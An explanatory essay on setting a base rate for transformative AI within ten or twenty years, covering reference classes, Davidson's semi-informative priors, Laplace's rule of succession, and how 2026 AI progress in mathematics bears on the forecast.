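# Setting a base rate for transformative AI within ten or twenty years, and updating it on the AI that already exists

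## What a base rate for transformative AI is

A base rate is how often an outcome occurs in a set of comparable cases, and forecasters use it as a starting probability. Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. A base rate for transformative AI is an estimate of how probable it is within the next ten or twenty years, based on how often and how quickly similar developments have come about. Forecasters make this estimate before looking closely at current AI research. It is difficult to make because transformative AI has few precedents and forecasters disagree about what would count as it.

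### Starting from similar cases

Tom Davidson points out in *Report on Semi-Informative Priors* that we already know buildings typically stand for many years. So if an office block opened a month ago, nobody would seriously guess from its age alone that it will stand for about another month. Davidson wrote the report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving.

Suppose a city has records of 1,000 office blocks, and owners demolished 100 of them within twenty years of opening. The base rate of early demolition is 10%, which is a sensible first estimate for a new block before anyone has inspected its foundations or read its owner's accounts. The 1,000 blocks are the reference class, the set of comparable cases used to calculate the base rate. Another forecaster might count only blocks in the financial district, where land is expensive and owners rebuild often, and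 get 25%. Both forecasters have counted correctly, but they disagree about which blocks the new one most resembles, and better records will not settle that. The disagreement is much wider for AI, because the possible comparisons range from mathematical conjectures to the industrial revolution.

The base rate comes before the details because a forecaster who starts with the details has to work out which steps lead to the outcome and how long each will take, and can be wrong about what the steps are. A record of similar cases already includes the delays and lucky breaks that nobody would have thought to put in a plan.

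### Changing the starting probability

The prior is the probability a person assigns to something before considering a piece of evidence, and the posterior is the probability they assign afterwards. Updating the prior is easiest in odds, the ratio of the chance that something happens to the chance that it doesn't. For example, a probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9.

Say the owner of the new block lets every floor on short leases only. In the city's records, 60% of the blocks that came down early had short leases from the start, against 15% of the blocks that stayed up. Short leases are thus four times as probable if the block will come down early as they are if it won't. That factor of four is the likelihood ratio, and the rule is to multiply by it:

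posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio = 1/9 × 0.60/0.15 = 4/9

Odds of 4 to 9 are a probability of 4/13, or about 31%. Counting the blocks gives the same answer. Of the 100 blocks that came down early, 60 had short leases, and so did 135 of the 900 that did not. That makes 195 short-lease blocks, of which 60, or about 31%, came down early.

Where people end up after seeing the same evidence depends on where they started. Someone who started at 1% ends up at about 4% after hearing about the leases, and someone who started at 50% ends up at 80%. Evidence matters only for how well it separates the two possibilities. If 95% of the demolished blocks had lifts and 95% of the survivors did too, the likelihood ratio for a lift is 1, so learning that a block has a lift should not change anyone's estimate.

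### Outside view and inside view

The 10% for the office block came from what forecasters call the outside view, forecasting from the record of similar cases. Someone who studied the owner's finances and the state of the steelwork would be taking the inside view, forecasting from the details of the case itself. Davidson borrows both terms from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, but broadens the outside view slightly to give some weight to loose analogies as well as close ones. He starts with an outside-view estimate, then raises or lowers it based on inside-view evidence.

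Keeping the two apart is difficult with AI because everyone has seen what chatbots can do. Davidson does it by imagining a person who went into isolation when AI research began, usually dated to a 1956 conference at Dartmouth College. Each year this person learns only how many researchers are working on AI, how much computation they use, and that nobody has yet built AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly software that matches humans across the board). The person also knows that a well-funded scientific field is explicitly trying to build AGI, that scientific fields have often achieved very ambitious goals within decades, and that developments as consequential as AGI are very rare. Using this sort of information as of the start of 2021, Davidson arrived at a central estimate of 8% for AGI by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%. He warned that the estimate rested on highly subjective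 judgements and was not his overall view, since it left out how good AI systems had become.

### What would count as the event

Davidson's 8% is the probability of AGI in a demanding sense, meaning software that matches any human at virtually any cognitive task and costs no more than the human would. A system that excels at mathematics but is very bad at running a project for a month would not qualify, nor would one that can do an accountant's job but costs ten times an accountant's salary.

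Transformative AI is a different target. Holden Karnofsky set out the idea in Open Philanthropy's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because that leaves so much to judgement, he added a more detailed version which a system can satisfy in any of three ways:

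- It can do, unaided, everything human scientists do in developing some other technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
- It can do, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages.
- It is itself the main driver of the transition, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

Karnofsky meant "transformative AI" to be less restrictive than AGI. A system that was superb at scientific research could transform the world even if it could do nothing else. The jobs test in his detailed definition concerns what a system *can* do, so a system could pass it before any economy had changed. Karnofsky accepted that neither of his definitions strictly implies the other.

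Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, complained that most people who encountered the definition took it to mean the "4th industrial revolution" of conference talks, which usually refers to something much smaller. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history and found that the change after the industrial revolution was far larger than those that accompanied the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. Other writers use "transformative" for smaller changes, so Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), proposed distinguishing several levels of societal transformation.

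A forecaster's date for transformative AI depends heavily on which event they have in mind. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, distinguishes when a capability first exists, when people use it widely, and when it measurably changes productivity, labour markets or security. American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into productivity gains across whole sectors. If AI followed that pattern, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. In one survey of AI researchers, the median date moved from 2047 to 2116 when the question changed from machines that outperform humans at every task to the full automation of labour. The gap between capability and economic effect may be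 much shorter for AI than for electricity, since software spreads quickly (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months) and capable systems might help with their own adoption. Sarma and colleagues do not think definitions explain all the disagreement between forecasters, because people in the same organisation, with similar training and the same data, often disagree widely about timing.

### Whether it has already happened

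On a weak enough definition, AGI already exists. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Musser distinguishes a system's level of intelligence from its generality. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general even though they were barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in 2023 that generality was enough to count as AGI, and that language models had it because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do.

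*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), by four academics at the University of California San Diego, makes a more demanding version of the case. It argues that no individual human is good at everything, so a fair standard for machines cannot require that either. Erika Johnson, in the university's account of the argument, describes three tiers of evidence, from lowest to highest: basic literacy and adequate conversation; olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields; and revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. The four academics judged in February 2026 that language models had cleared the lower two. In September, the AGI Society reports in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), OpenAI disclosed a proposed proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. One internal model had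 generated the proof and a second had formalised and verified it, and results of that kind belong in the top tier.

Company leaders have made stronger claims with less argument. When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a press report that Siegler (2026) quotes in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said AGI had arrived. The AGI Society found that neither man had tied his statement to a definition or a test, and added that no generally accepted test exists.

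Models tend to reach top scores on existing tests for AGI before the tests' designers accept that AGI has arrived. The organisation ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and it built a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, ARC-AGI-3, to measure how far models fall short of that. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% under the standard conditions and 99.9% when it could carry its own reasoning over from one move to the next. By November, ARC Prize was listing models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at between 97% and 100%. It had said when it launched the test that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it kept to that position, noting that the games, unlike the world, have fixed rules and closed goals.

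AI still falls short of stricter definitions, though by less than it used to. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues score AI on ten cognitive abilities, with 100% as the level of a well-educated adult. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with long-term memory among the worst gaps. In *Do we already have AGI?*, written early in 2026, Todd judged that AI met none of four prominent definitions. OpenAI's own definition, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", would mean that employers would rather hire the AI for almost any job. Todd wrote that models were still worse than almost everyone at some things, such as managing a task that runs for more than a couple of days or learning from experience over more than about a week. Some of his list is surely out of date, since it predates Astra. But OpenAI's own figures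 for Astra, collected by the AGI Society, include 72.6% on a test of operating a computer and 41.4% on one called AutomationBench, which are hard to reconcile with "virtually any cognitive task".

Forecasters who define "transformative" by AI's effects on the world often take it to mean a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. US output has grown by an average of 3.1% a year since 1947 (Econbrowser, *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3*, 2026), so a tenfold acceleration would mean about 30% a year. The latest estimate for the third quarter of 2026 is an annual rate of 4.3% (Brown, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, 2026), which is above that average but far below 30%. Part of that growth comes from spending on AI equipment, which is different from growth that AI systems produce by doing work.

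Counting years without success makes sense only for a definition that no system has yet met. Anyone who accepts the argument from San Diego has nothing left to forecast, and cannot treat the years since 1956 as an unbroken run of failures.

### Two questions, and what a starting point already contains

When a definition of transformative AI has not yet been met, a forecaster has to choose a starting probability that it will be met in the next ten or twenty years, then decide how much the existence of today's systems should change that probability. The starting probability is the prior. The change depends on a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable systems like today's are if AGI is ten years away than if it is fifty years away. Impressive systems might be about equally probable in both cases, so their existence alone does not determine the ratio. The update could also lower the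 probability. Davidson, writing before the current generation of models, allowed that someone who thought the AI of the day was much worse than AGI might reasonably go well below his 8%.

The two decisions are linked because some starting points already include evidence from existing AI systems. A count of years since 1956 includes no information about what AI can do. Davidson's recluse would give the same probability whether laboratories had produced Astra or a much less capable system, provided the researchers and computation were the same. With either starting point, all the evidence from existing systems still has to be added. Survey answers and market prices already reflect some of this evidence, because the researchers surveyed and the traders who set the prices have used the products and read the news.

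In 2016 Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10% or more. This is close to Davidson's 8% for the same year, but Karnofsky's figure already takes into account the AI systems of 2016. He explains in the Open Philanthropy post that he reached it largely by discussing recent progress with a few AI researchers. Raising his figure because of those systems would count the same evidence twice, but raising it for what laboratories have built since would be legitimate. Similarly, respondents to the survey that gave 2047 answered in 2023, when they had seen GPT-4 but not Astra, so only the progress since then is left to add.

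## Choosing what to compare AI with

The forecaster who counted every office block in the city and the one who counted only those in the financial district faced what philosophers call the reference class problem. Every event belongs to many classes, the outcome is more frequent in some than in others, and there is no rule for picking the right one. The choice makes a large difference for AGI. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, the full report behind the 8% estimate, Davidson used four classes, and the annual chances he drew from them range from 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 50.

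### Why no rule picks the class

The logician John Venn gave an example in the nineteenth century. Suppose living in Madeira harms nine in ten English people but helps nine in ten people with tuberculosis. John Smith is English and has tuberculosis. Both statistics can be true, but they support opposite advice about whether he should live there.

We could look up English people with tuberculosis, but Smith might also be fifty years old and a former miner, and each extra detail changes the frequency and leaves fewer people to count. The narrowest class contains only Smith, whose outcome is not yet known. Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher who took probabilities to be frequencies, recommended the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. This rule doesn't help when there are good figures for English people and for tuberculosis patients but none for people who are both.

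Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that this problem affects the other main accounts of probability as well as frequency theories like Reichenbach's. Someone who thinks a probability is just a degree of belief must still decide how strongly to believe that Madeira will help Smith, and the two statistics support different answers. Hájek proposed treating conditional probability as the basic notion. Madeira then has one chance of helping Smith given that he is English, and a different chance given that he has tuberculosis. A forecaster who followed this approach would give the chance of AGI next year *given that it is an ambitious engineering project*, or *given that it is an economic revolution*, and argue separately about how much weight each deserves.

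An insurer makes thousands of predictions, so it can check which groupings of drivers predicted claims well last year and adjust. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the reference class problem at scale*, argue that statistical methods can greatly reduce the problem of choosing a comparison group when there are many predictions, but cannot solve it for a single case. The first arrival of AGI is a single case, so its forecasters have to rely on judgement.

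### The case for starting with past cases

People who plan from the details are usually too optimistic, even when they know how similar plans turned out. In 1976 Daniel Kahneman was on a team writing a school curriculum in Israel, and the members estimated they would need 18 to 30 months. He asked the team's curriculum expert how other teams had done. The expert said that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. A few minutes earlier, the expert's own estimate had been as hopeful as everyone else's. The team took eight years. Kahneman told the story in a 1993 essay with Dan Lovallo. Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* quotes their conclusion that, when applied with equal skill, the outside view is "much more likely to yield a realistic estimate".

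Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned the idea into a procedure. He and his colleagues compared planned and final costs for 258 transport projects. Rail projects cost 45% more than planned on average, bridges and tunnels 34% more, and roads 20% more. In 2004 the British government began telling planners to add a correction for such overruns to their estimates. A rail planner who wanted an even chance of staying within budget had to add 40%, and one who wanted an 80% chance had to add 57%.

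This is the outside view at its best, because it draws on hundreds of finished projects of the same kind. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, complained in his 2021 post "Taboo 'Outside View'" that people use the prestige of such results to support much looser methods. He had seen the term applied to extrapolating a trend, deferring to experts, correcting for a known bias and distrusting any idea that sounds strange. Some of these methods may work well, but Flyvbjerg's results on railways are not evidence that they do. Kokotajlo suggested dropping the term and naming the method. His advice is useful here because the arguments below use different methods. Davidson mostly counts cases, David Roodman extrapolates a curve, and some of the resistance to early dates comes from distrust of strange ideas.

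In 2010, Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to how people used the phrase "outside view" in arguments. One side would announce that it was taking the outside view, treat every detail the other side raised as an excuse, and consider the matter closed. He accepted the method for cases like a student predicting when they will finish an essay, because the next essay closely resembles the previous ones. With a new kind of event, each side can pick a reference class that favours it and claim to be taking the outside view, which forecasters call "reference-class tennis".

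Freitas-Groff replies that a reference class should start the conversation, and that even a long dispute over which class to use is informative. Some classes will look more plausible than others, and the dispute shows which comparison someone must rely on to reach a very high or very low estimate. I think this modest defence is sound if the forecaster reports all the classes and not just their favourite.

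### Davidson's four classes

Davidson lists several reference classes, takes an annual chance of success from each, and weights them by how relevant they seem. His figures are for the first year of serious research, usually 1956, and his formula lowers the chance after each year of failure.

| What Davidson compares AGI with | Annual chance at the start | How informative he finds it |
|---|---|---|
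| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | above 1/3,000; conservatively 1/300; optimistically 1/50 | most |
| Developments that transformed work and society | below 1/130 | somewhat |
| Transformative technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | below 1/100, or below 1/300 on a stricter assumption | weakly |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | least |

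The argument from ambitious technologies is that science has an excellent record of developing them. Davidson lists 11 major advances, which took a median of 75 years. Experts regard AGI as feasible in principle, and well-funded organisations are trying to build it, so he thinks it would be wrong to give them a very low chance of success after a century of effort. He treats an annual chance of 1/3,000, which implies only about a 3% chance over that century, as a floor. His conservative 1/300 implies 25% over the same period, and the optimistic 1/50 implies an even chance within 50 years.

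A list of successes leaves out the failures, so it overstates the chance of success. Taken at face value, a median of 75 years implies a first-year chance of about 1/76. But suppose that for every two successes on the list, three equally serious efforts failed. Then only 20% of all efforts succeeded within 75 years, and the first-year chance drops to about 1/300. More failures would lower it further. Davidson's conservative figure is also about 1/300, and he did adjust it for selection bias, but he had no list of failures to count, so the size of the adjustment is a guess.

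Davidson uses the technologies of 2020 to check that his method does not predict too many transformative breakthroughs. If AGI should be given a decent annual chance because a scientific field is working on it, so should other technologies in the same position. He supposes there are ten transformative ones and expects fewer than 0.5 of them to arrive in a decade. Ten technologies over ten years make 100 technology-years, so the current annual chance for each must be below 1/200. This is compatible with a first-year chance of up to 1/100, because under his formula a century of failure lowers 1/100 to 1/200. He gives the exact numbers very little weight, since both inputs are rough assumptions.

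Davidson had much better data for mathematical conjectures. The research group AI Impacts had looked at how long notable conjectures stay open, without choosing especially hard ones. It found that an open conjecture had about a 1 in 170 chance of being resolved in the next year of research. But Davidson doubts that settling a conjecture is much like building AGI, so he gives this class the least weight.

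Davidson combined the four by judgement and settled on a first-year chance between 1/1,000 and 1/100, with 1/300 in the middle, "perhaps higher". Across the full spread, the probability of AGI by 2036 ranges from about 0.5%, for a first-year chance of 1/3,000, to 12%, for 1/50, counting calendar years from 1956. He calls all four arguments fairly weak and says a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. He also says he picked these classes because he could get numbers out of them, and that others may be more relevant.

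Davidson's reviewers suggested several alternatives, including hard business problems and the time between a technology's conception and its realisation. The most pessimistic was a class of "crazy-hard ancient ambitions", such as immortality, teleportation, soothsaying, turning lead into gold cheaply and flying to the moon. Of these, people have managed only to fly to the moon, after thousands of years of dreaming about it. Yet astronauts landed there in 1969, 66 years after Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published his rocket equation, which is slightly faster than Davidson's median advance. The moon landing therefore belongs in both classes, and how long it took depends on whether we count from when people first dreamed of it or from when the engineering began.

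### How often the economy has been transformed

Davidson assumes that two developments have transformed work and society, the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Two in roughly 10,000 years is about 1 in 5,000 a year. His ceiling of 1 in 130 is nearly forty times higher because he makes the chance in any year proportional to that year's technological progress, and progress was very slow for most of history. In a related calculation, he measures progress by growth in French output per person and finds as much progress in the nearly 7,000 years from 5000 BC to 1956 as in 139 average years after 1956. Weighting years by world population instead gives 168, and weighting them by world economic growth gives 220.

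In a 2000 paper, the economist Robin Hanson used the history of economic growth as his evidence, fitting estimates of world output over two million years with three modes of growth. Output doubled about every 224,000 years when people lived by hunting, every 909 years under farming and every 6.3 years under industry. (The 6.3 comes from his curve-fitting and is too fast for recent decades, since an economy growing at 3% a year doubles in about 23 years.) Each new mode was over a hundred times faster than the last, and another step of that size would have output doubling about every two weeks.

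Hanson also used the pattern to estimate roughly when the next change might come. Output grew by a factor of a few hundred under hunting before farming took over, and by a similar factor under farming before industry took over. It has now grown by a comparable factor under industry, which he said weakly suggests that a new mode could appear within a century. The evidence is weak because the pattern includes only two transitions.

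Roodman used a smooth curve instead of separate modes. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for Open Philanthropy, he fitted estimates of world output since 10,000 BC with a model in which a larger economy grows faster, subject to random shocks. Without the shocks, the idea is that the growth rate g depends on output Y:

g = a × Y^b

If b is above zero, growth keeps speeding up, and output becomes infinite after 1/(b × g₀) years, where g₀ is today's growth rate. Infinite output is impossible, so the date is best read as when growth would be explosive by if nothing slowed it. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* summarises Roodman's result as explosive growth by 2043–2065.

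Growth over the last few decades has been slower than this curve predicts. If b is one half, which is roughly what the long history suggests, and growth is 3% a year, the wait is 1/(0.5 × 0.03), or about 67 years from now. For the simple formula to give a date between 2043 and 2065 when started in 2020, the world economy would have needed to grow by between 4% and 9% that year. Those dates are earlier because they come from the long record.

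US output per person has grown at close to 2% a year for about 150 years. Electricity, cars, antibiotics and computers all arrived in that time without changing the rate for long. A forecaster who looked only at this period would conclude that even very important inventions have little lasting effect on the growth rate.

A common explanation covers both the acceleration of growth and its later steadiness. For most of history, more output fed more people, more people had more ideas, and the ideas raised output again. That loop weakened when richer families started having fewer children. AI that could do research might restore it, because more output would pay for more computers, which would do the work of more researchers. If this is right, Roodman's curve is not independent evidence about when such AI will arrive, because growth returns to the curve only if something restores the loop, and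 AI is the main candidate. Davidson reviewed the arguments in a separate report and concluded, in a passage Karnofsky quotes, that explosive growth and stagnation are both plausible.

### Whether rarity is evidence about the date

Many people at first find forecasts of transformative AI this century too wild to accept without extremely good arguments. Karnofsky did too, and tried to put numbers on that reaction. Someone who expects their startup to be the next Google has a heavy burden of proof because almost no startups become Google. Karnofsky looked for a similar reason to demand strong evidence for his own forecast of a more than 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two in three by 2100.

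He found the heaviest one by counting centuries. He gave a 15–30% chance that this is the most important century in some sense. Humans have existed for between 500 and 50,000 centuries, depending on who counts as human. If the future is as long as the past, a century picked at random has between a 1 in 1,000 and a 1 in 100,000 chance of being the most important. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, the chance is below 1 in 10 million.

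Karnofsky replied that this century is not a random pick. Civilisation is only about 10,000 years old and has already explored the solar system. If it ever spreads across the galaxy, it could plausibly start within the next 1,000 centuries, so the chance that it starts in any given one is about 1 in 1,000. He admitted that this is still about a hundred times too low for his forecast. He added that the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history, that growth at today's rate cannot continue for more than about another 80 centuries, and that programmable computers are less than a century old.

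These are good reasons to set aside the lowest figures. But each one replaces the class of all centuries with a narrower class, such as centuries of fast growth or centuries with computers. The narrowest class contains only this century, just as the narrowest class for John Smith contained only him. The reply removes most of the burden of proof but doesn't provide a probability. Karnofsky turns to Davidson's estimates for that, and they are slightly lower than his own.

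He takes the objection from steady growth more seriously and calls it reasonable. He says it makes him especially sceptical of forecasts of transformative AI by 2036, though he suspects the past 200 years may be a "blip" in a longer acceleration. He gives less weight to the complaint that AI researchers have wrongly predicted human-level AI many times. Luke Muehlhauser's review of past forecasts found that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that few experts after that discussed it as a medium-term prospect. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about commercial "expert systems" for narrow tasks. So there have been fewer failed AGI booms than people often assume, and perhaps only one clear case.

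All these arguments run together two questions: when AGI will arrive, and how much it will change the economy when it does. For any given decade,

chance that AGI transforms the economy = chance that AGI arrives × chance that it transforms the economy if it arrives

The rarity of past transformations limits the probability that AGI will arrive and transform the economy, but it can't settle how likely AGI is to arrive or how likely it is to transform the economy if it does. Davidson's ceiling of 1/130 a year comes to about 7% a decade. Someone who is sure that AGI would transform the economy must then put the chance of its arrival within a decade at 7% or less. Someone with strong separate reasons to put that chance at 35% can stay within the same ceiling by giving AGI at most a 20% chance of transforming the economy if it arrives.

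Freitas-Groff estimated a rough base rate for how often major inventions turn out to be transformative. His estimates range from about 1% to 18%, with a weighted average of about 14%, though he warns that the definitions are subjective. AGI is probably more likely to be transformative than that average suggests, because by definition it can do virtually every cognitive job, whereas a steam engine or a telephone does only one kind of job.

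The rarity of transformative technologies could still be evidence about when transformative AI will arrive if the most powerful technologies are also the hardest to build. Davidson believes that a technology's impact is relevant to how hard it is to build. One reason to agree is that people have always had the strongest incentives to build the most valuable things, so the ones that don't exist yet are likely to be hard to build. Nuclear weapons are one exception. Physicists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and in July 1945 the United States tested a bomb over a thousand times more powerful than any conventional one.

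The answer therefore depends on the event being forecast. The rarity of economic transformations counts fully against transformative AI arriving soon, but it counts against AGI arriving soon only to the extent that it reflects the difficulty of building powerful technologies. Beyond that, it is a reason to doubt that AGI would transform the economy. Using 1/130 as a ceiling on the annual chance of AGI makes sense only for someone who already expects AGI to be transformative.

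### A class that AI has changed

Mathematical conjectures had the best data of Davidson's four classes, and AI has since changed how quickly they are resolved. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), by Damon Binder, an AI risk researcher at Coefficient Giving, tracks the open problems that papers mention most often. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved within six months, more than in all of 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a year was four. Of the top 300, 95 were resolved in 2026, according to Binder's count as quoted in *Mathematical Proofs by AI* (Techno | Phil | oSoph, 2026). AI systems, or people working with them, resolved 88 of those, and people alone resolved seven.

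At a rate of 1 in 170 a year, fewer than two of those 300 problems should have been resolved. The older figure had held up reasonably well until then. Fewer than 32 problems from a list of 100 were resolved in the 34 years to 2025. That is less than one a year, the same order of magnitude as AI Impacts' estimate.

The change extends beyond the famous problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes OpenAI's October release of results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems it had given to a model. OpenAI lists 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. That is about 230 full solutions, and each result took an average of roughly three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing. At the old rate, mathematicians would have needed about ten years to resolve as many out of 4,000.

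Counts like these also depend on who keeps the list. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website of problems posed by Paul Erdős, and 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025. Quanta Magazine (2026) notes that some had been solved years earlier, but nobody had connected the solutions to the list. Better record-keeping cannot explain the progress made in 2026, though. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof runs to tens of thousands of pages, and Techno | Phil | oSoph reported in early December that mathematicians had not yet finished checking it.

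For a starting probability that leaves out what AI can do, 1/170 is still the right figure for this class, because it describes how quickly human mathematicians settle hard questions. Nearly a third of the top 300 problems were settled in 2026, but this new rate mostly reflects how good AI is at mathematics, which belongs in the update on existing systems. Putting it into Davidson's table would wrongly imply a one in three chance of AGI arriving next year.

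AI could make the other classes less reliable too. Davidson's 11 advances took a median of 75 years because people did all the research. If AI begins to speed up chemistry or engineering as it has mathematics, the times in that list will be a poor guide to how long a scientific field takes to reach its goals. Mathematics may be unusually easy to speed up, since a computer can check a proof and nobody has to build anything or wait for an experiment. How far the speed-up will spread is uncertain, and there is no earlier case to measure it by.

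### Whether any comparison is close enough

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2024 that estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of many similar drivers. There are no past cases of extinction from AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor thought none of the events proposed as substitutes was similar enough to use. On their view, a forecaster who picks one anyway is reporting a personal judgement, and expressing it as a number makes it look better supported than it is.

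Freitas-Groff collected reference classes for extinction caused by AGI, from the spread of humans among other animals to defects in consumer products. His estimates of the probability by 2070 varied more than 1,600-fold, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he combined the classes. He still thought the exercise worthwhile, because it gave a reason for concern that did not depend on speculation, and because most of the classes did not support a probability of extinction above 50%.

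The objection is weaker against forecasts of when AGI will arrive. No technology has ever wiped out humanity, but scientific fields have often succeeded or failed at very ambitious goals. Davidson's estimates also vary less, from 1/3,000 to 1/50, a factor of 60. He hoped that several weak arguments together would show which values are reasonable, even if none was convincing alone. That works best when the arguments have different flaws, but his four partly share one, since they all rely on his judgement about what AGI resembles.

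The objection has more force in policy, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor were writing about. A government that restricts AI research because of a probability owes people a better justification than a forecaster's choice of analogy. A person deciding what to study or how to invest doesn't have to persuade anyone, and will act on some view of AGI's timing whether or not they write down a number. A range of 1/1,000 to 1/100 is still useful to that person. It is too high to justify ignoring AGI for the next twenty years but, before considering evidence from existing systems, too low to justify planning on its arrival.

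## From years without success to a probability

Davidson used the comparison cases to estimate the chance of AGI in the first year of serious research at between 1/1,000 and 1/100. Seventy years have since passed without AGI, and each one is some evidence that AGI is hard to build. A forecaster needs a rule for lowering the chance after each year without success, and a way to combine the chances for the years ahead. The best-known rule is Laplace's rule of succession, which he illustrated by calculating the probability that the sun will rise tomorrow.

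### The sunrise problem

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined someone who knows nothing about the universe except that the sun has risen on each of the last n days, and asked how likely this person should think a sunrise is tomorrow. Dividing the number of sunrises by the number of days gives 100%, which is far too confident after only three days.

Laplace assumed that the sun has a fixed but unknown chance p of rising each day, and that at the start every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally probable. For any given p, the chance of n sunrises in a row is p^n. The average of p^n over all the values of p is 1/(n + 1), and the average of p^(n + 1), the chance of one more sunrise in the row, is 1/(n + 2). Dividing the chance of n + 1 sunrises by the chance of n gives the chance of a sunrise tomorrow:

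chance of another sunrise = (n + 1)/(n + 2)

This is the rule of succession. After three sunrises it gives 4/5. An easy way to remember it is to add two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without, and take the fraction of days on which the sun rose. Forecasters call these days virtual observations.

The rule works equally well for an unbroken run of failures. Treat each year of AI research as a trial that either produces AGI or does not. After n failures, the chance that the next year also fails is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which leaves 1/(n + 2) for success. There were 64 failed years between the Dartmouth conference of 1956 and the end of 2020, so the chance for 2021 was 1/66. To cover the 16 years from 2021 to 2036, Davidson multiplies the chances of failure together:

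65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81, or about 80%

Each denominator cancels the next numerator, so only the first numerator and the last denominator remain. This gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

### Why Laplace's rule is too optimistic about AI

Someone applying this rule at Dartmouth would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year and 91% in the first ten. Nobody who knows how long ambitious research usually takes would accept those figures. The rule gives them because it uses only the record of trials, so, as Davidson points out, it would give the same figures for building a ladder to the moon or touching a goat.

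The early optimism still raises today's forecast. Sixty-four failures bring the annual chance down from 1/2 to 1/66, but a forecaster who had started with a lower chance would now be below 1/66. Under Laplace's rule, past failure is the only reason to doubt that AGI will arrive next year, but the difficulty of the project was already a reason for doubt in 1956.

The rule's answer also depends on the length of a trial, because the rule always gives the first trial a 50% chance of success, whether that trial lasts a month or two years. The chance of AGI in the first ten years is 91% with one-year trials, 99.2% with one-month trials, and 83% with two-year trials. By 2020 the choice hardly mattered, since one-month and one-year trials both give 20% for 2021 to 2036. But a rule whose answer for 1956 depends so much on the length of a trial is a poor guide to how hard AGI is.

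### Davidson's repair

Davidson keeps Laplace's method of updating but lets the forecaster choose four things that Laplace's rule fixes or takes for granted:

- **First-trial probability, 1/N.** This is the chance of success on the first trial, before any failures. Laplace's value is 1/2.
- **Virtual successes, v.** This number sets how strongly the forecaster holds the starting view. Laplace's value is 1.
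- **Start date.** Failures before this date say very little about the chance of success after it.
- **Trial.** This is the unit of effort, such as a calendar year.

If there are v virtual successes and they make up a fraction 1/N of the virtual observations, there must be vN virtual observations in all. Adding n real failures raises the total to vN + n and leaves the number of successes at v. The chance that the next trial succeeds is therefore

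v/(vN + n) = 1/(N + n/v)

In the denominator, N represents how hard AGI looked before anyone tried to build it, and n/v represents how much harder the failures have made it look. With N = 300 and one virtual success, 64 failures lower the annual chance from 1/300 to 1/364.

With one virtual success, the chances of failure cancel as they did for Laplace, and the chance of at least one success in the next m trials is

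m/(N − 1 + n + m)

With no failures yet and m equal to N − 1, the formula gives one half. A first-trial probability of 1/300 therefore means that, at the outset, there was an even chance of AGI within 299 years. For the 16 years from 2021 to 2036, the formula gives 16/(299 + 64 + 16), or 16/379, which is Davidson's 4.2%.

Choosing N from a chance over a longer period also stops the answer from depending on whether the trials are years or months. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 10% chance of AGI in the first 20 years. N − 1 is then 180 if the trials are years and 2,160 if they are months. Every term in the formula is twelve times larger in months, so the twelves cancel.

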